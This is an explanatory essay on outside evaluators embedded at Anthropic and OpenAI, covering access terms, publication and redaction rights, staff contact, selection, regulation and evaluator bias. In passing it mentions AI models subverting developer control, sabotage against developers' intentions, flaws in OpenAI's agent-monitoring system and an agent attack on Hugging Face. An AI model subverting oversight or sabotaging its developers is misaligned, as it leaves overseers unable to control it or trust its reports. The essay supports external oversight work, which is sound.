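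METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Donors cover its costs, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes among its criteria that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion more easily than the operational one, because it could lose any one company's goodwill and still fund its work, but it can't study a company's unreleased models without that company's permission.

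### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had already tried such an arrangement at OpenAI that summer.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work under the new terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

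The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Six | Two, for three weeks | Six, for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with some exclusions | Internal code and documents, under escort | Material relevant to four agreed claims |
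| **Staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| **Publication** | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | A broad summary; no right to disclose redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the underlying network) as excluded from METR's access. The first two are unlikely to matter much to most risk claims, although a lab could put lawyers in charge of an awkward investigation to make it privileged. Architecture may matter more, because the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that new designs could make a model's reasoning harder to read, and an evaluator who can't see the design may struggle to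 judge such a warning.

Anthropic has reserved these terms for METR. It is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. If it publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved a critical one. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

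Apollo's access at OpenAI is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert control and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That agreement is useful if OpenAI keeps it in good faith, but Apollo would find it hard to prove a breach because it would need to know what the withheld information showed.

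### What staff can tell an evaluator

Conversations with staff are especially useful for finding a reporting gap. An engineer who thinks the risk is 10% when her company says 4% could tell an on-site evaluator without approaching a regulator or accusing anyone of lying. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks.

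OpenAI controls these conversations more tightly. If someone it has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried employee would probably assume that her managers would learn of the contact. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the Slack messages that OpenAI's staff send each other. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

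Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Attestation can correct an employee's misunderstanding, and it produces a dated company statement that investigators could later compare with internal records. But if an employee reveals that executives privately believe a higher figure than they publish, the company decides whether to confirm it. The rule therefore gives OpenAI the most control over the evidence that could expose its own deception.

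Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the new programme and its choice of assessors, but agreed that the access falls short of the pledge. They seem right about the access, since employees don't normally need approval to talk to colleagues. Still, Altman may have meant the promise in September and discovered afterwards how much his company disliked the details.

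### The right to publish

OpenAI's control over publication has varied from one evaluation to the next. When METR (2026) published its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. This disclosure helped readers judge the results, but they couldn't know what METR would have published without the approval requirement.

Two months later, METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they explicitly noted, so readers could see roughly where the evidence was incomplete.

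For the summer trial, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its system for monitoring AI agents and published a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The summary did include weaknesses in the system, so OpenAI had not suppressed all the bad news. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

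A company has good reasons to redact some details, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard. The most useful protection against abuse of redaction is an evaluator who has read the full text and can tell the public whether the redactions change its meaning. METR has that right at Anthropic. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its own conclusions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of the pilot was OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo describe the conditions it worked under.

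### Selection and dismissal

Both labs chose their own evaluators, so they could have picked sympathetic ones, but OpenAI's choices are somewhat reassuring. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the labs, considered OpenAI's four partners credible. He was less sure that Goodfire's role counted as independent evaluation, because it looked to him like contract work for OpenAI. According to a press report he cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

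A lab can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back when its engagement ends. Apollo's engagement with OpenAI lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of six weeks. Both organisations will probably want to return. Evaluators would be freer to criticise a lab if they had a fixed term of several years and the lab had to publish its reasons for ending the arrangement early.

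### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Embedded evaluation is too new to have much of a record, but METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In the first, a pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harm that a model causes by acting against its developer's intentions.

Anthropic gave the argument to its alignment stress-testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety claims, and to METR. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, asked follow-up questions, and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic revised its report several times as a result, and METR revised its review. METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low and judged the redactions justified.

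The process resembled adversarial collaboration, with a critic who didn't share Anthropic's financial stake. But repeated revisions can wear a critic down, and the final texts alone don't show who persuaded whom. METR attached an appendix describing the process, but a complete record of the changes would be better because it would show how large the original disagreements were.

METR used its access in a similar way when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, reading the original text and assessing the redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). An outsider who does this can detect a palter that no reader of the public version would notice, such as a true sentence that becomes misleading when the company removes the next one.

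The two organisations disagreed more sharply over another Anthropic report, from February 2026. One section addressed the catastrophic risk that could arise if models automated AI research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

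METR published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the updated review, and promised another review if the final wording affected its opinion. This is the clearest case of outside review changing one of Anthropic's risk claims. It doesn't prove that the original conclusion was false, or that Anthropic's stake distorted it. An argument can be too weak for its conclusion because its writers wanted that conclusion or because they were rushed.

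METR also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the February report. An outsider who can read internal critics' own words can check whether the company has represented them fairly. Arthur Andersen, for example, misrepresented Carl Bass's views in its files.

### Who can stop a release

METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives it the right to publish, so it could tell the public that a risk report was inadequate, but Anthropic would still decide whether to go ahead with a release.

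Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy that year left the decision to its chief executive and a designated officer, who had to inform the board before going ahead. Both companies have since revised their policies or begun revising them.

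Chief executives usually have a larger financial stake than the safety staff who advise them, so these procedures protect the analysis from financial interests better than they protect the decision. A board committee is further from the daily pressure to release a model, though its members still have duties to the company. The committee could better resist that pressure if evaluators reported to it directly and executives could not edit the evaluators' report first. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving boards the full, unredacted audit.

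### What governments require

OpenAI gives the White House accord as the reason for some of its new assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that these assessments support its commitment to independent assessment of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary, and a company can claim to have honoured it with a much weaker arrangement than METR's at Anthropic.

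The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They report that evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time, all of which can make their findings less reliable. A company could offer two weeks with the finished model and call that appropriate, while an evaluator might reasonably want two months and the training records. A regulator can't judge who is right without minimum standards for model access, information and time.

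California's SB 53 requires labs to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't oblige them to use any. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

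The exchange in that version of SB 813 looks risky if a company's motives are unknown. Liability gives a company that privately knows about a danger a reason to fix it, while the audits feasible today can't rule out that the company is hiding the danger. A lab that deceived its certifier might therefore have escaped both safeguards. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by cancelling the liability protection for any company that withheld relevant evidence.

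### Trade secrets

Labs worry that evaluators could carry valuable information to competitors or let hackers steal it. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, partly for this reason.

METR has tried to address the concern with its own procedures. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which staff use to label documents and message channels. New employees practise answering awkward questions about secret information, and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs. OpenAI went further in the summer trial by requiring the two visitors to use OpenAI devices, which never left the building.

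These precautions can't remove the danger. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But working on a lab's own premises and devices limits the information an evaluator could lose. Labs already trust thousands of employees with confidential material, and while the need to protect secrets may justify escorting evaluators, it doesn't necessarily justify hiding evidence from them.

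### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice, while six researchers would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents.

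His point about coverage is sound, but a small team can still find widespread problems if it samples well. Suppose a lab produces 1,000 safety documents in a month and the evaluators can read 300, which they choose at random. If five of the 1,000 reveal the same problem, the evaluators have about an 83% chance of reading at least one of the five. If only one document reveals it, the chance is 30%. The team would do much worse if the lab chose the 300. Evaluators' freedom to choose what they read therefore matters as much as how many of them there are, and the lack of that freedom is the main weakness of a narrowly scoped assessment.

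More evaluators would help with the rare problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations share work through consortia and subcontracting, since few have expertise in AI, security and corporate governance at once. They also want evaluators to be accredited, because a rapid increase in demand could attract people who only complete checklists. Until more qualified evaluators are available, it seems sensible to assign the existing ones first to unreleased models and internal agents, which the public can't test.

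### Closeness to the labs

Evaluators who share an office with a lab's staff may come to think of themselves as part of its safety effort. That could bias them even without pay, just as having a side biased the advisers in the company-sale experiments.

Evaluators may also be biased in the opposite direction, toward overstating risk. METR studies catastrophic risks from AI, and donors who fund such work probably take those risks seriously, so an evaluator could feel some pressure to find dangers that justify more funding. METR's record shows little sign of a fixed bias either way, since it agreed with Anthropic's pilot report and found a later one inadequate. But these are only two cases, and nobody can check METR's conclusions against the true risks, which are unknown.

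OpenAI has brought in several organisations at once but has mostly given them different questions, so one assessor will rarely be able to contradict another. Having them examine the same question separately could expose self-serving bias.

### Reviews that arrive late

Labs release models faster than outsiders can review the arguments about them. Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in an August 2026 report. METR published its review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 before either review came out, so people deciding at launch whether to trust the model had neither.

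Evaluators can work before a release, as METR did with Claude Opus 5.5, but then they have less time and the company has a stronger interest in a quick answer. Embedding evaluators in the company may ease this conflict, because they can follow a model through training instead of starting when it is nearly finished. This is one reason Apollo's pilot covers training and internal use.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit should state the conditions under which it remains valid and expire when they no longer hold. Slow-changing matters such as a company's governance would get periodic deep reviews, while software would monitor faster changes. A new model or serious incident would trigger another review. The Hugging Face attack would have done so, since it revealed behaviour that earlier assessments may not have considered. An expired audit would block a release only if the law or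 the company's own rules required a current one, but a lab could no longer present it as evidence about a new model.
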